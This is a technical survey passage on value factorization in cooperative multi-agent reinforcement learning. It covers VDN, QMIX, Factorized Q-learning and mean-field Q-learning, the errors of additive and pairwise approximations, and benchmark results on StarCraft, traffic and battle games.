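By 2018 there were good reasons to use only individual terms. They took little computation to maximise, suited agents that could not communicate, and did well in StarCraft II, a computer game in which two armies fight. In experiments by Rashid and colleagues, each agent controlled one unit with a limited view, and the game's built-in AI controlled an identical enemy army at medium difficulty. Rashid and colleagues used six maps with three to nine units per side and trained each method 20 times.

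Independent learners did not learn to win consistently on any map. VDN won most battles on the two maps with only Marines, five on one and eight on the other. QMIX had the highest win rates overall, though VDN matched it on the eight-Marine map. QMIX's lead over VDN was largest on two maps with mixed armies, where VDN did worse than a fixed rule of attacking the nearest enemy. On one of these maps, and on a smaller mixed-army map, QMIX learned to block the enemy's close-combat units with its own while its long-range units fired from safety.

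QMIX's advantage over VDN came partly from access to the state. Without it, QMIX performed about as well as VDN or slightly better. On mixed armies, good results required both the state and a non-linear mixing network. The tests show that individual terms were enough for useful teamwork in these battles, but they included no method with pairwise terms, so they don't show whether adding such terms would have helped.

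### Two hunters

Individual terms can fail badly when agents get a high reward for acting together but a penalty for acting alone. Suppose two hunters each choose to catch a dangerous animal or leave it. The team receives a reward of 10 if both catch, p if only one does, and 0 if neither does. While exploring, each hunter independently catches with probability q.

A hunter who catches has a partner with probability q and is alone otherwise, so the average reward is 10q + p(1 − q). A hunter who leaves the animal gets pq on average, because the other may catch alone. The difference is

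10q + p(1 − q) − pq = 10q + p(1 − 2q)

In the best additive fit, weighted by how often each joint action occurs, each hunter's two values differ by exactly this amount. The partner's term cannot change the difference, because the partner behaves the same on average whatever the hunter does. An additive method therefore favours catching only if 10q + p(1 − 2q) is positive. With q = 0.1, this expression is +0.2 at p = −1 and −0.6 at p = −2.

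| Who catches | Share of trials | True value, p = −1 | Fitted value, p = −1 | True value, p = −2 | Fitted value, p = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1% | 10 | 0.28 | 10 | −1.34 |
| One | 18% | −1 | 0.08 | −2 | −0.74 |
| Neither | 81% | 0 | −0.12 | 0 | −0.14 |

At p = −2 both hunters leave the animal and give up a reward of 10. This failure, called relative overgeneralization, occurs when agents avoid an action that is best if they coordinate because it scores badly on average against partners who are still exploring. Independent Q-learners compare the same two averages, so adding their terms does not help.

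The result depends on how the hunters explore. With q = 0.1, their preference switches at p = −1.25. With q = 0.5, the penalty cancels out, and the expected value of catching is 5 higher than that of not catching for every p. But random exploration gives q = 0.5 only when there are two actions. If catching is one of five equally likely actions, q is 0.2, and a penalty of more than 3⅓ makes the hunters prefer not to catch.

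Once a preference has formed, it tends to sustain itself, so the team's eventual habit depends on where it starts. At p = −2, catching is worse than leaving by 0.6 when hunters catch the animal 10% of the time, but better by 10.6 when they catch it 90% of the time (q = 0.9).

QMIX can tolerate a larger penalty. With q = 0.1 and p = −2, the best monotonic fit assigns 10 to catching together and about −0.36 to every other joint action, so both hunters catch. The best fit favours leaving only when p falls below about −3.4, though training may settle on a worse fit at smaller penalties. A pairwise term can represent the game for any p, but the hunters still have to try catching together often enough to learn its value.

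Son and colleagues observed this failure in a two-agent game with three actions per agent. The team earned 8 if both agents chose A, −12 if only one did, and 0 otherwise. After 20,000 steps of fully random exploration, the greedy joint actions of both VDN and QMIX earned 0. QMIX's estimate for every joint action that included A was −8.08, close to the average payoff of those actions, −8 (one 8 and four −12s).

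They also tested teams of two and four predators, which received a reward of 1 when at least two caught a prey together and a penalty of P when one caught it alone. With P = 0.5, VDN and QMIX learned to hunt. With four predators and P at 1 or 1.5, both methods learned to run away from the prey. Later experiments with eight predators produced similar failures.

### How a sum assigns credit

The hunters' calculation is a special case of a formula by Wang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*. They study a simplified form of Q-learning that alternates between two steps. It first computes a target y for every joint action from the current values, and then finds the individual terms that fit these targets with the lowest squared error. When every agent can tell the full state from what it observes, the solution is

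Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = E[y | aᵢ] − ((n − 1)/n) E[y]

Both averages are over the joint actions in the data for state s. One can also add a constant to each agent's term if the constants sum to zero. The formula holds if the agents chose their actions independently and every joint action has some chance of occurring.

The first average is the target when agent i takes action aᵢ and the others behave as they did in the data. Subtracting an average over all joint actions removes most of the reward the team would have received anyway. In the hunters' game with p = −2, catching gets −0.8 − ½(−0.26) = −0.67, and two such terms add up to the −1.34 in the table.

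This is close to an established way of dividing credit, which takes the team's value and subtracts the average value it would have if the agent acted in its usual way. Here, only (n − 1)/n of that average is subtracted, which leaves each agent a share, so the terms still add up to the team's value. If every joint action earns 12 in a team of three, each agent gets 4, whereas subtracting the full average would give each agent 0. The total must be right because Q-learning uses it to compute the next target.

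### When the values diverge

Repeating this fit can make the values grow without limit. Wang and colleagues prove this using an example with two agents, two actions and two states. In the first state, the team earns 1 if both agents choose action 1 and nothing otherwise. The team stays in that state unless both agents choose action 2, which moves it permanently to a second state with no rewards. The best policy is for both agents to always choose action 1, and with γ = 0.9 it is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

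Suppose the data contain all four joint actions equally often and the current estimate for the first state is exactly right.

| Joint action | Target | Additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 12 |
| One chooses 1, the other 2 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 7 |
| Both choose 2 | 0 | 2 |

The fit picks the right joint action but assigns it a value of 12, which the next round of targets uses. The estimate then rises to 14.25 and 16.78. In general, each round changes an estimate V to ¾ + (5γ/4)V, which grows exponentially whenever γ is above 0.8, regardless of the starting values. VDN with neural networks also diverged on this task. The agents still choose correctly as the values diverge, but in a larger problem such errors can cause bad decisions in earlier states, as in the two-step game.

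Data from the agents' current policy reduce the problem. If each agent takes its greedy action except for a share ε of the time, when it picks at random, the growth factor in this example is γ(1 + ε²/4) instead of 5γ/4. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the estimate settles at about 10.2, close to the true 10. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that, for problems with a unique optimal policy and a small enough ε, the update leaves unchanged at least one set of additive values that leads to the optimal policy. Learning is not guaranteed to reach those values, as the hunters' two habits show.

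They also tested learning from fixed data on nine StarCraft maps, using all the experience a VDN team had collected during training. A new VDN trained on this data performed poorly. QTRAN and QPLEX, two methods designed to represent any joint Q-function that satisfies individual-global-max, did much better. In theory, a method that can represent all such functions converges to the optimal values from any data that cover every joint action, provided the agents can determine the full state from their observations. But QTRAN only approximates this class of functions, and Wang and colleagues caution that QPLEX may not scale well.

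### Where these methods stand in 2025 and 2026

Sums and monotonic mixing are still standard tools. Bista teaches both but calls the additive assumption restrictive. *Agent Q-Mix* uses QMIX's mixing network to train teams of language models. *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) builds on QMIX for control problems.

Findik and Azadeh, in *Coordinated Q-Functionals* (2025), extended the approach to continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint. Each agent's network outputs the coefficients of a function, often a polynomial, that gives the value of an action. The agent evaluates many sampled actions at once and takes the best one. Training combines the agents' values by a sum or a monotonic function. The method matched or outperformed FACMAC, a leading method that trains policies directly, on five of six tasks.

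Much of the other recent work tries to overcome the limits of these methods. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls QMIX's monotonic condition a significant limit and reviews attempts to get around it. One attempt, Weighted QMIX, gives some joint actions more weight in the fit. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026) lists several more expressive ways to combine individual terms, and some newer mixers multiply the terms together.

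Individual terms remain the obvious choice when agents cannot communicate at run time. But Böhmer and colleagues list power grids, automatic factories and taxi fleets among the applications that allow a central or distributed controller. Agents in these systems can search for a joint action together, which makes pairwise terms practical.

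## 2018: individual and pairwise terms with one shared model

Pairwise tables become too large to store when a team has hundreds of agents. Five hundred agents form 124,750 pairs, and if each agent has ten actions, the tables for those pairs have almost 12.5 million entries for a single state. Factorized Q-learning, first posted in 2018, avoids this by computing each pairwise term from two short vectors and using one model for all agents. The technique of using short vectors comes from recommender systems, which predict how much a person will like a film or product.

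### Factorization machines

The factorization machine, which Rendle (2010), in *Factorization Machines*, introduced, predicts a number y, such as a film rating, from n input variables:

y = w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ over pairs i < j of (vᵢ · vⱼ) xᵢxⱼ

Each variable xᵢ has a weight wᵢ and a vector vᵢ of k numbers, where the designer chooses k. The inner product vᵢ · vⱼ, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, replaces a separate weight for each pair of variables.

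The shared vectors help when data are sparse. In an example from Rendle, Alice has never rated *Star Trek*, so there are no data to estimate a separate weight for that pair. But Alice has rated *Star Wars*, and other people's ratings suggest that the two films have similar vectors. The inner product of Alice's vector and the *Star Trek* vector therefore gives a usable estimate of that weight.

A joint action can be written in this format with one variable for each combination of an agent and an action, equal to 1 when the agent takes that action and 0 otherwise. The formula then consists of a constant, an individual term for each agent and a low-rank term for each pair of agents. It still gives an estimate for two actions that a pair of agents has never tried together, based on what happened when each agent acted alongside others.

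Adding up all the pairs one by one takes about kn²/2 multiplications. Rendle reduces this to a multiple of kn with an identity. Writing vᵢf for entry f of vector vᵢ,

Σ over pairs of (vᵢ · vⱼ) xᵢxⱼ = ½ Σ over f of [ (Σ vᵢf xᵢ)² − Σ vᵢf² xᵢ² ]

The square of a sum contains the product of each pair of entries twice and the square of each entry once, so subtracting the squares and halving the result leaves each pair's product once. For the vectors (1, 2), (3, 0) and (−1, 1), with all three variables equal to 1, the inner products of the pairs are 3, 1 and −3, which add up to 1. The identity gives the same answer without computing any of these inner products. The vectors sum to (3, 3), whose squared entries add up to 18. The squares of the six original entries add up to 16, and half the difference is 1.

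Rendle notes that a similar argument works for interactions of three or more variables if they too are built from short vectors, so the computation needed to evaluate a sum is no reason to stop at pairs. Finding the best joint action is still NP-hard in general, because inner products of long enough vectors can express any set of pairwise weights, including those of a maximum cut problem.

Short vectors also restrict which pairwise terms a model can represent. One component is enough for the two-action matching game, where the reward is 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. Each agent's vector entry is +√5 for one action and −√5 for the other, so the product is 5 for a match and −5 for a mismatch, and adding a constant of 5 gives the correct rewards. If two agents have to match on one of m actions, an exact representation needs m − 1 components.

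### From the full Q-function to an average

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Factorized Q-Learning for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems*, start from a separate Q-function for each agent i, which estimates that agent's own discounted future reward and depends on everyone's action:

Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ)

The first approximation keeps a term for agent i's action and a term for each pair that includes agent i:

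Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + λ₀ Σ over j ≠ i of Vᵢ(s, aᵢ) · Uᵢ(s, aⱼ)

Here Vᵢ and Uᵢ are short vectors and λ₀ is a constant that sets the weight of the pairwise part. This step drops all interactions of order three or more, as well as pairs that don't include agent i. It also assumes that short vectors are enough to represent the remaining pairwise interactions, which Zhou and colleagues consider reasonable because low-rank approximations work for single agents.

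Next, the agents are assumed to be homogeneous, so one Q, one V and one U serve all of them:

Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) + λ₀ Σ over j ≠ i of V(sᵢ, aᵢ) · U(sⱼ, aⱼ)

Zhou and colleagues justify this step on the grounds that the agents are alike, but the formula makes a further approximation by replacing the full state s with each agent's own state. A third agent's position can then affect a pair's term only if one of the pair observes it. Neither V nor U receives both agents' states, so only the inner product can capture effects that depend on the two agents' relative position. Whether agents are alike enough to share a model became a separate research question.

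The remaining steps are algebra. V(sᵢ, aᵢ) is the same in every pair, so it can move outside the sum, and with λ = λ₀(n − 1) the sum becomes an average:

Qᵢ ≈ Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) + λ V(sᵢ, aᵢ) · Ūᵢ

where Ūᵢ is the average of U(sⱼ, aⱼ) over the other agents. This is exact as long as the number of agents stays the same. When agents drop out, as soldiers do in a battle, a fixed λ keeps the total weight of the others constant, while a fixed λ₀ would let it shrink.

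Three neural networks compute Q, V and U. The saving is easiest to count in a problem with a single state, where tables can take their place. For 500 agents with ten actions each and vectors of length eight:

| Representation | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|
| Individual and pairwise tables | 12,480,000 |
| Factorization machine with a vector for each agent and action | 45,001 |
| One shared Q, V and U | 170 |

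The last figure does not depend on the number of agents. If a system has several kinds of agents, each kind gets its own shared model.

The two separate vectors matter more here than in a factorization machine. Zhou and colleagues compare them to the vectors in word2vec, which learns one vector for a word as the target and another for the same word as context. If V and U were the same, two agents in the same state that chose the same action would have identical vectors, and their inner product could never be negative. The model then could not represent a game with a reward of 1 when two identical agents choose different actions and 0 when they choose the same one, even with the individual term.

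### A worked example with three agents

Suppose three agents are in the same state, each chooses 0 or 1, and λ = 2. The shared model has these values:

| Action | Q | V | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 2 | (3, −1) | (0, 2) |

If agent 2 chooses 0 and agent 3 chooses 1, the average of their U vectors is (½, 1). For agent 1, action 0 is then worth 1 + 2 × (1 × ½ + 2 × 1) = 6, and action 1 is worth 2 + 2 × (3 × ½ − 1 × 1) = 3. The same calculation for every combination gives:

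| Actions of the other two | Average U | Value of choosing 0 | Value of choosing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | (1, 0) | 3 | 8 |
| One 0, one 1 | (½, 1) | 6 | 3 |
| Both 1 | (0, 2) | 9 | −2 |

The agents share a model and a state, so this table applies to all of them. For the joint action (0, 0, 1), agents 1 and 2 each have a value of 6 and agent 3 has a value of 8. This difference makes sense if each agent has its own reward. If they share one reward, all three values estimate the same quantity and should be equal, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

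### The pairs each agent leaves out

Agent 1's function has no term for the pair of agents 2 and 3. Suppose the shared reward is 10 if the actions of agents 2 and 3 match, plus another 1 whenever agent 1 chooses action 1. When all joint actions are equally frequent, the best fit for agent 1 is 5 for action 0 and 6 for action 1. The true values are 10 and 11 if the others match, and 0 and 1 if they don't. Every fitted value is off by 5, but action 1 is worth 1 more than action 0 in both the fitted and the true values, so agent 1 still chooses correctly.

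This holds in general. A term that depends only on the other agents' actions adds the same amount to all of agent i's options, so leaving it out cannot change agent i's best reply. (Effects of a single other agent need not be lost, because the model can keep one component of V constant and let U carry them.)

The wrong values can still do harm because they pass into the estimates for earlier states. Agent 1 may then misjudge an earlier action that makes it easier for agents 2 and 3 to match. Correlated actions in the data can also distort the fit. If agents 2 and 3 happen to match more often when agent 1 chooses 0, the model may attribute their reward to agent 1's action.

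### Replying to the previous actions

The exact Q-learning target for agent i would require a search over all joint actions in the next state. Zhou and colleagues instead hold the other agents' actions fixed at what they have just done and let agent i choose its best reply:

yᵢ = rᵢ + γ Qᵢ⁻(s′, aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ), where aᵢ* maximises Qᵢ(s′, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here a₋ᵢ is the other agents' previous actions, and Qᵢ⁻ is the older copy of the network that deep Q-learning uses for its targets. The agents choose their actions by the same rule. The number of options to compare falls from the product of the agents' action counts to their sum. For 500 agents with ten actions each, that is a drop from 10⁵⁰⁰ to 5,000. The averages also take little computation, because the U vectors can be summed once and each agent's own vector subtracted from the total.

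At run time, each agent needs to know every other agent's state and last action, so Zhou and colleagues assume a central controller that passes this information on. The agents don't need to run a joint search or know the others' next actions.

The rule resembles coordinate ascent, which maximises a function by improving one variable at a time. Because coordinate ascent uses a single function and makes one change at a time, the value never falls, although the process may stop at a joint action that no single agent can improve. Factorized Q-learning differs because each agent maximises a different function and all agents change their actions at the same time.

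In the three-agent example, (0, 0, 1) is stable because no agent would gain by switching. But if all three start at 0, each could raise its value from 3 to 8 by switching alone to 1. When they all switch at once, each agent's value falls to −2. The best reply to two agents choosing 1 is 0, so all three switch back, and the cycle repeats. If only one agent had switched, the team would have reached a stable joint action.

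Zhou and colleagues say their rule resembles a parallel form of coordinate descent that has been proven to converge for convex functions, but they note that Q-functions may not be convex. The method always converged in their experiments, and they leave a proof to future work. Random exploration can break a cycle like the one above, but it does not guarantee that the agents settle on a good joint action.

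When agents have separate rewards, holding the others at their last actions may work better than a full search for the joint action that maximises agent i's function. The full search assumes that the other agents will act for agent i's benefit.

### Mean-field Q-learning

*Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which shares four authors with the work on Factorized Q-learning, also begins with pairs. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write agent i's Q-function as an average over its N neighbours:

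Qᵢ(s, **a**) = (1/N) Σ over neighbours j of Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, aⱼ)

The approximation then replaces the neighbours with a single imaginary neighbour that takes their mean action ā. Each action is a list with a 1 in the position of the chosen action and 0 elsewhere, so ā lists the share of neighbours choosing each action. If the possible actions are left and right, and three of four neighbours move left, ā is (0.75, 0.25).

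A Taylor expansion around ā gives the error of this replacement. The first-order terms cancel, because the neighbours' deviations from their own mean add up to zero. What is left is

(1/2N) Σ over neighbours j of Rⱼ

where Rⱼ depends on how strongly the pairwise function curves and how far neighbour j's action is from the mean. Yang and colleagues prove that each Rⱼ lies between −2M and 2M if M limits how fast the function's gradient can change. The total error is then at most M in size. This limit does not shrink as the number of neighbours grows. Yang and colleagues expect the remainders to cancel when agents are similar, but they cannot cancel if the function curves upwards everywhere, since every Rⱼ is then positive or zero.

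For example, suppose a neighbour's effect is the square of the number it chooses, and two neighbours choose 0 and 2. Their average effect is (0 + 4)/2 = 2, but the effect of their average choice is 1. The error comes from treating the action as a number. With the list encoding, the average effect is 0 times the share choosing 0 plus 4 times the share choosing 2, which is exactly 2. For any finite set of actions, an average of identical pairwise functions is a weighted sum of the shares in ā, so the function can be written with no remainder.

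However, the neural network that takes ā as input can be nonlinear in ā, so it can represent more than pairwise terms. For instance, it could learn that an agent earns a reward only when exactly half its neighbours choose 1, which is a high-order interaction. Factorized Q-learning cannot represent this in general, because its value is linear in the average of the U vectors. But U depends on each neighbour's state, whereas the mean action loses which neighbour took which action, so an attack by a distant ally counts the same as one by a nearby ally.

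Yang and colleagues prove that mean-field Q-learning converges to the values of a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that each one-step game that arises during training has an equilibrium that is either best for everyone or a saddle point, although Yang and colleagues found that learning could converge without this. One step of the proof also requires the temperature, which controls how randomly the agents choose, to stay above a positive threshold, while another assumption has it fall to zero. The theorem therefore does not settle whether the method converges as the agents become greedy.

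In one test, Yang and colleagues used the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism in which each site on a grid points up or down and tends to point the same way as its neighbours. They treated the sites of a 20-by-20 grid as agents whose rewards had exactly the pairwise form, a sum of pairwise terms. The learned behaviour closely matched a conventional simulation, including the temperature of about 1.2 at which the grid loses its overall alignment.

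### The traffic game

Both groups tested their methods on a game that stands for sending cars onto a road without causing congestion. Each agent chooses a whole number from 0 to 9, and the reward depends only on the total x:

x · exp(−(x − μ)²/σ²)

Yang and colleagues used μ = 400 and σ = 200. Zhou and colleagues added a second reward of the same form with μ = 0 and σ = 100. Both groups compared their methods with independent learners and with a multi-agent actor-critic, which trains policies alongside a value estimate that uses all the agents' actions.

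| Method | 100 agents, two targets | 500 agents, two targets |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | good | failed |
| Multi-agent actor-critic | among the best | failed |
| Mean-field Q-learning | worst | almost the best |
| Factorized Q-learning | top | top |

Zhou and colleagues attribute their method's success to the pairwise terms. But they did not test the same network without V and U, so the effect of those terms is hard to separate from other differences between the methods.

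The game with 100 agents requires little coordination. Agents choosing at random have an average total of 450, which Zhou and colleagues use to explain why independent learners did well. The factor x in front of the exponential moves the best total from 400 to about 445, so random play is even closer to the optimum than if the best total were 400. On average, random play earns about 98% of the maximum reward of 423.

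This makes the poor result of mean-field Q-learning with 100 agents puzzling. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a mean action is less accurate in a smaller group. However, all the methods Yang and colleagues tested, including mean-field Q-learning, did very well with 100 agents and one target. The added target creates only a small second peak, worth about 48 at a total of 84. Differences in implementation or training may explain the gap better than the number of agents does.

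With 500 agents, random play has an average total of 2,250 and earns almost nothing, so agents exploring independently learn almost nothing about what to change. In tests by Yang and colleagues with 500 and 1,000 agents, their two mean-field methods learned and four other methods failed. Agents don't need to take on different roles to score well, since all 500 choosing 1 earns 389, or 92% of the maximum. A shared model makes it easy for all agents to choose the same action, but sharing alone was not enough, because the independent learners in these tests also shared a network and failed.

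### Why pairwise terms suit the traffic reward

The traffic reward contains interactions of every order. The power series of its exponential includes x³, x⁴ and all higher powers of the total x. Since x is a sum over agents, x³ contains products of three agents' actions, x⁴ contains products of four, and so on.

The square of the total, by contrast, needs only individual and pairwise terms:

x² = Σ xᵢ² + 2 Σ over pairs of xᵢxⱼ

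A sum of individual and pairwise terms can therefore represent any quadratic function of the total, and the traffic reward is almost quadratic near its peak. The table compares the reward with the quadratic 423.0 − 0.01164(x − 445)², which has the same height and curvature at the peak.

| Total x | True reward | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 345 | 319.9 | 306.7 |
| 395 | 394.8 | 394.0 |
| 445 | 423.0 | 423.0 |
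| 495 | 395.0 | 393.9 |
| 545 | 322.2 | 306.5 |
| 2,250 | 0.0 | about −37,500 |

When 100 agents choose at random, about 95% of their totals lie between 393 and 507, where the quadratic is off by less than 3, so the dropped interactions make almost no difference there. With 500 agents, the totals spread much further during training, and no single quadratic fits the whole range. A model can still select good actions if its peak is in the right place, so a good score no longer shows that its values are accurate.

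Factorized Q-learning can express the part of the quadratic that affects agent i's choice with one-component vectors. Let y be the total of the other agents' actions. The terms in xᵢ², xᵢ and xᵢy affect agent i's choice, while those in y² and y do not. The model can put xᵢ² and xᵢ in the individual term and build xᵢy from a V proportional to −xᵢ and a U equal to xⱼ. Most of y² consists of pairs among the other agents, which the model leaves out, but this does not change agent i's best reply.

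Even with these terms, agents that reply to each other's previous actions could swing between two totals that earn almost nothing. If 100 agents all chose 0, each one's best reply is 9, which brings the total to 900. Each then prefers 0, which returns the total to zero. Factorized Q-learning still scored well, so its exploration or the errors in its learned values must have prevented reactions this extreme.

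A smooth reward like this one is an easy test of the truncation. Games with sharp thresholds are a harder test, and a later study measured the exact error in several small ones.

### Battles between armies of 64

The second shared test was a battle between two armies of 64 soldiers on a grid in the MAgent simulator. A soldier can move to or attack nearby cells. In the default settings, which Yang and colleagues used, a soldier earns 5 for a kill and 0.2 for hitting an enemy, and loses a little for moving, attacking an empty cell or being hit.

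Zhou and colleagues trained each method against itself for 2,000 rounds, then had Factorized Q-learning fight each rival method 100 times. It outperformed mean-field Q-learning and two versions of independent Q-learning. In self-play, it also learned faster and reached more kills and higher rewards. These self-play results are weaker evidence because both sides use the same method and a high kill count may only mean fiercer fighting.

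In the full version, each soldier needs the last actions of all its living comrades, which becomes demanding in larger armies. Zhou and colleagues therefore tried a version in which soldiers use only the actions of comrades within a radius of 13. This resembles a coordination graph whose edges change as the soldiers move. The neighbour-only version still did well against the other methods, so distant pairs were apparently not essential in this game.

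Yang and colleagues reported that mean-field Q-learning clearly beat independent Q-learning, and that the methods ranked in the same order with 8, 144 and 256 agents. They also found that independent Q-learning far outperformed both of their actor-critic methods, one of which used mean actions.

*Represented Value Function Approach for Large Scale Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, 2020) repeated the comparison with the same parameter settings, but the methods ranked differently. Ren trained each method three times and had the 18 armies fight more than 200,000 battles. During training, the two sides always started in separate camps, but half the comparison used random starting positions. Ren also added a variant that averages neighbours' states as well as their actions and learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The table gives the average share of battles won.

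| Method | Separate camps | Random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted neighbours, actor-critic | 74.7% | 93.9% |
| Independent actor-critic | 71.9% | 57.6% |
| Mean-field actor-critic | 69.1% | 46.0% |
| Mean-field Q-learning | 35.6% | 6.6% |
| Weighted neighbours, Q-learning | 25.5% | 69.3% |
| Independent Q-learning | 21.0% | 22.6% |

Mean-field Q-learning again beat independent Q-learning when the armies started in camps, but both lost heavily to the actor-critic methods. With random starting positions, mean-field Q-learning came last. A mean action is probably less informative when friends and enemies are mixed together. The strong results of the weighted variants suggest that knowing the neighbours' positions helps. Factorized Q-learning has access to neighbours' states through U, but Ren did not include it in the comparison.

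The results also depend on the choice of opponents. In the camp battles, mean-field Q-learning had a higher overall win rate than Q-learning with weighted neighbours, but their direct matches were almost even, at 3,941 wins to 3,983. Against the weighted actor-critic, mean-field Q-learning won 2,465 battles and Q-learning with weighted neighbours won none. The three rivals that Zhou and colleagues chose are therefore a narrow basis for ranking Factorized Q-learning. Furthermore, running 100 battles per rival averages out random variation between battles, but not between training runs.

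### The argument from Blume

Both groups cite the economist Lawrence Blume's *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction* (1993) to support using pairs. Zhou and colleagues cite it for the idea that pairwise interactions simplify a system while keeping the essence of its complex relationships. Yang and colleagues cite it for the claim that a pairwise approximation implicitly preserves interactions between any two agents.

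Blume's model assumes the pairwise form. Players sit on a grid and each interacts with a few neighbours. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, which continues the study with the same model, defines a player's payoff as the sum of the payoffs from two-player games with each neighbour. The model has no interactions among three or more players, so the results cannot show that pairwise terms are enough when such interactions exist.

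The model does show how local choices spread over time. Suppose each player has four neighbours, prefers to match them, and does better by choosing action 0 once at least one neighbour chooses it. Blume proves that if two adjacent players choose 0, everyone on a finite grid will eventually choose 0. Players who never interact directly thus influence each other through a chain of neighbours. This supports Yang and colleagues' claim about indirect influence, but the influence takes many steps, and a chain of pairs cannot reproduce a reward that depends on three simultaneous actions.

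Whether a group reward can be split into pairwise terms depends on its rules. In a public goods game, each player decides whether to pay into a common fund, which is multiplied by some factor and divided equally among the players. Szabó and Király (2025) note in *Derivation of potential for group interactions in evolutionary games* that the standard game is a sum of two-player games, because each contribution adds the same amount whatever the others do. Versions in which the fund pays out only above a minimum number of contributors generally cannot be split this way. The three-sensor rule in Kok and Vlassis's experiment is a threshold of this kind.

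## 2019 to 2021: measuring what is lost without interactions of three or more agents

Researchers had been dropping higher-order interactions since 2001 without directly measuring the resulting error. In 2019, Castellini and colleagues began measuring it in small games where they knew the value of every joint action. A decomposition from statistics explains most of their results, including the seemingly paradoxical finding that a more accurate model can lead agents to choose a worse joint action.

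### Splitting a Q-function by order

The decomposition applies to one state at a time. It assumes that the agents explore independently, so one agent's action gives no information about another's. Write E[Q] for the average Q-value under this exploration, and E[Q | aᵢ] for the average when agent i takes action aᵢ and the others explore. The first parts are

g₀ = E[Q]

gᵢ(aᵢ) = E[Q | aᵢ] − g₀

gᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) = E[Q | aᵢ, aⱼ] − gᵢ(aᵢ) − gⱼ(aⱼ) − g₀

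Likewise, the part for a larger group is the average value given the group's actions, minus the parts of all smaller groups inside it. The part for the whole team is whatever remains, so the parts add up to Q exactly. Statisticians call this the Hoeffding decomposition or functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance). It works for any number of actions with any probabilities. When each agent has two equally likely actions, the parts are multiples of parity functions.

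For example, suppose a door opens only if three agents all push, opening it is worth 8, and each agent pushes half the time.

| Agents pushing | True value | Constant | Individual parts | Pairwise parts | Three-way part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 | 3 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Each agent's individual term is 1 if the agent pushes and −1 if it doesn't. Each pairwise term is 1 if the two agents take the same action and −1 otherwise.

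Every part averages to zero over the action of any one agent in its group, so different parts are uncorrelated. For any two different groups, at least one agent belongs to only one of them. When only that agent's action varies, one group's part stays constant and the other's averages to zero, so their product averages to zero. The variance of Q is therefore the sum of the variances of its parts. For the door, the three individual parts, three pairwise parts and one three-way part each have a variance of 1, so the variance of Q is 7.

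The best fit with individual and pairwise terms, by mean squared error, is therefore the decomposition cut off after order two. Any other fit of this form differs from it by a sum of individual and pairwise terms. That difference is uncorrelated with the dropped parts, so it can only increase the error. The smallest possible mean squared error is thus the summed variance of the dropped parts. For the door, it is 1 with individual and pairwise terms and 4 with individual terms alone.

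Wang and colleagues' formula for individual terms is a special case, since their terms add up to g₀ + Σ gᵢ. They also explain that the formula needs independent exploration because a closed-form solution without that assumption would solve any least-squares problem with binary weights, and no such general solution is known.

Regression on data can still find the best fit numerically. *COSAC* (2026), a method for assigning credit within cooperative teams, does this for individual terms. It encodes each joint action as a row of zeros and ones, with one position for each action of each agent, and fits a weight for each position to a batch of team rewards. A small penalty on large weights stabilises the estimates for rare actions. Apart from that penalty and sampling noise, the result is the best additive approximation under the distribution that produced the batch.

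### How exploration changes the error

Truncation error depends on how the agents explore as well as on the task, because exploration changes the averages in the decomposition. If each agent pushes the door with probability q, the three-way part is 8(a₁ − q)(a₂ − q)(a₃ − q), where aᵢ is 1 if agent i pushes and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 64[q(1 − q)]³.

| Probability of pushing | Variance of Q | Error with pairwise terms | Share of variance lost |
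|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 7.00 | 1.00 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 15.99 | 0.26 | 2% |

A pairwise model cannot represent more than half of the variation in value when agents rarely push, but it can represent almost all of it when they push most of the time. In Q-learning, the agents' behaviour changes during training, so the best pairwise approximation changes too, even if the task stays the same.

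### Six games with six agents

Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019), in *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained sums of terms on games that end after one joint action. They extended the study in 2021 to larger teams and larger groups. The main games have six agents:

| Game | Actions per agent | Team reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 2 | The number of agents in the smaller group, when each agent joins one of two groups |
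| Firefighting | 2 | For each burning house, 2 if one agent fights the fire and 3 if two do |
| Aloha | 2 | For each island that sends a radio message, 2 if no neighbouring island sends and −1 otherwise |
| Climb | 3 | 6 if all choose action 0, 3 if nobody does, and 0 otherwise |
| Penalty | 3 | 6 if all choose 0 or all choose 2, 3 if all choose 1, 0 if only some choose 1, and −6 if nobody chooses 1 and the team mixes 0 and 2 |
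| Platonia | 2 | 6 if exactly one agent sends a telegram, and 0 otherwise |

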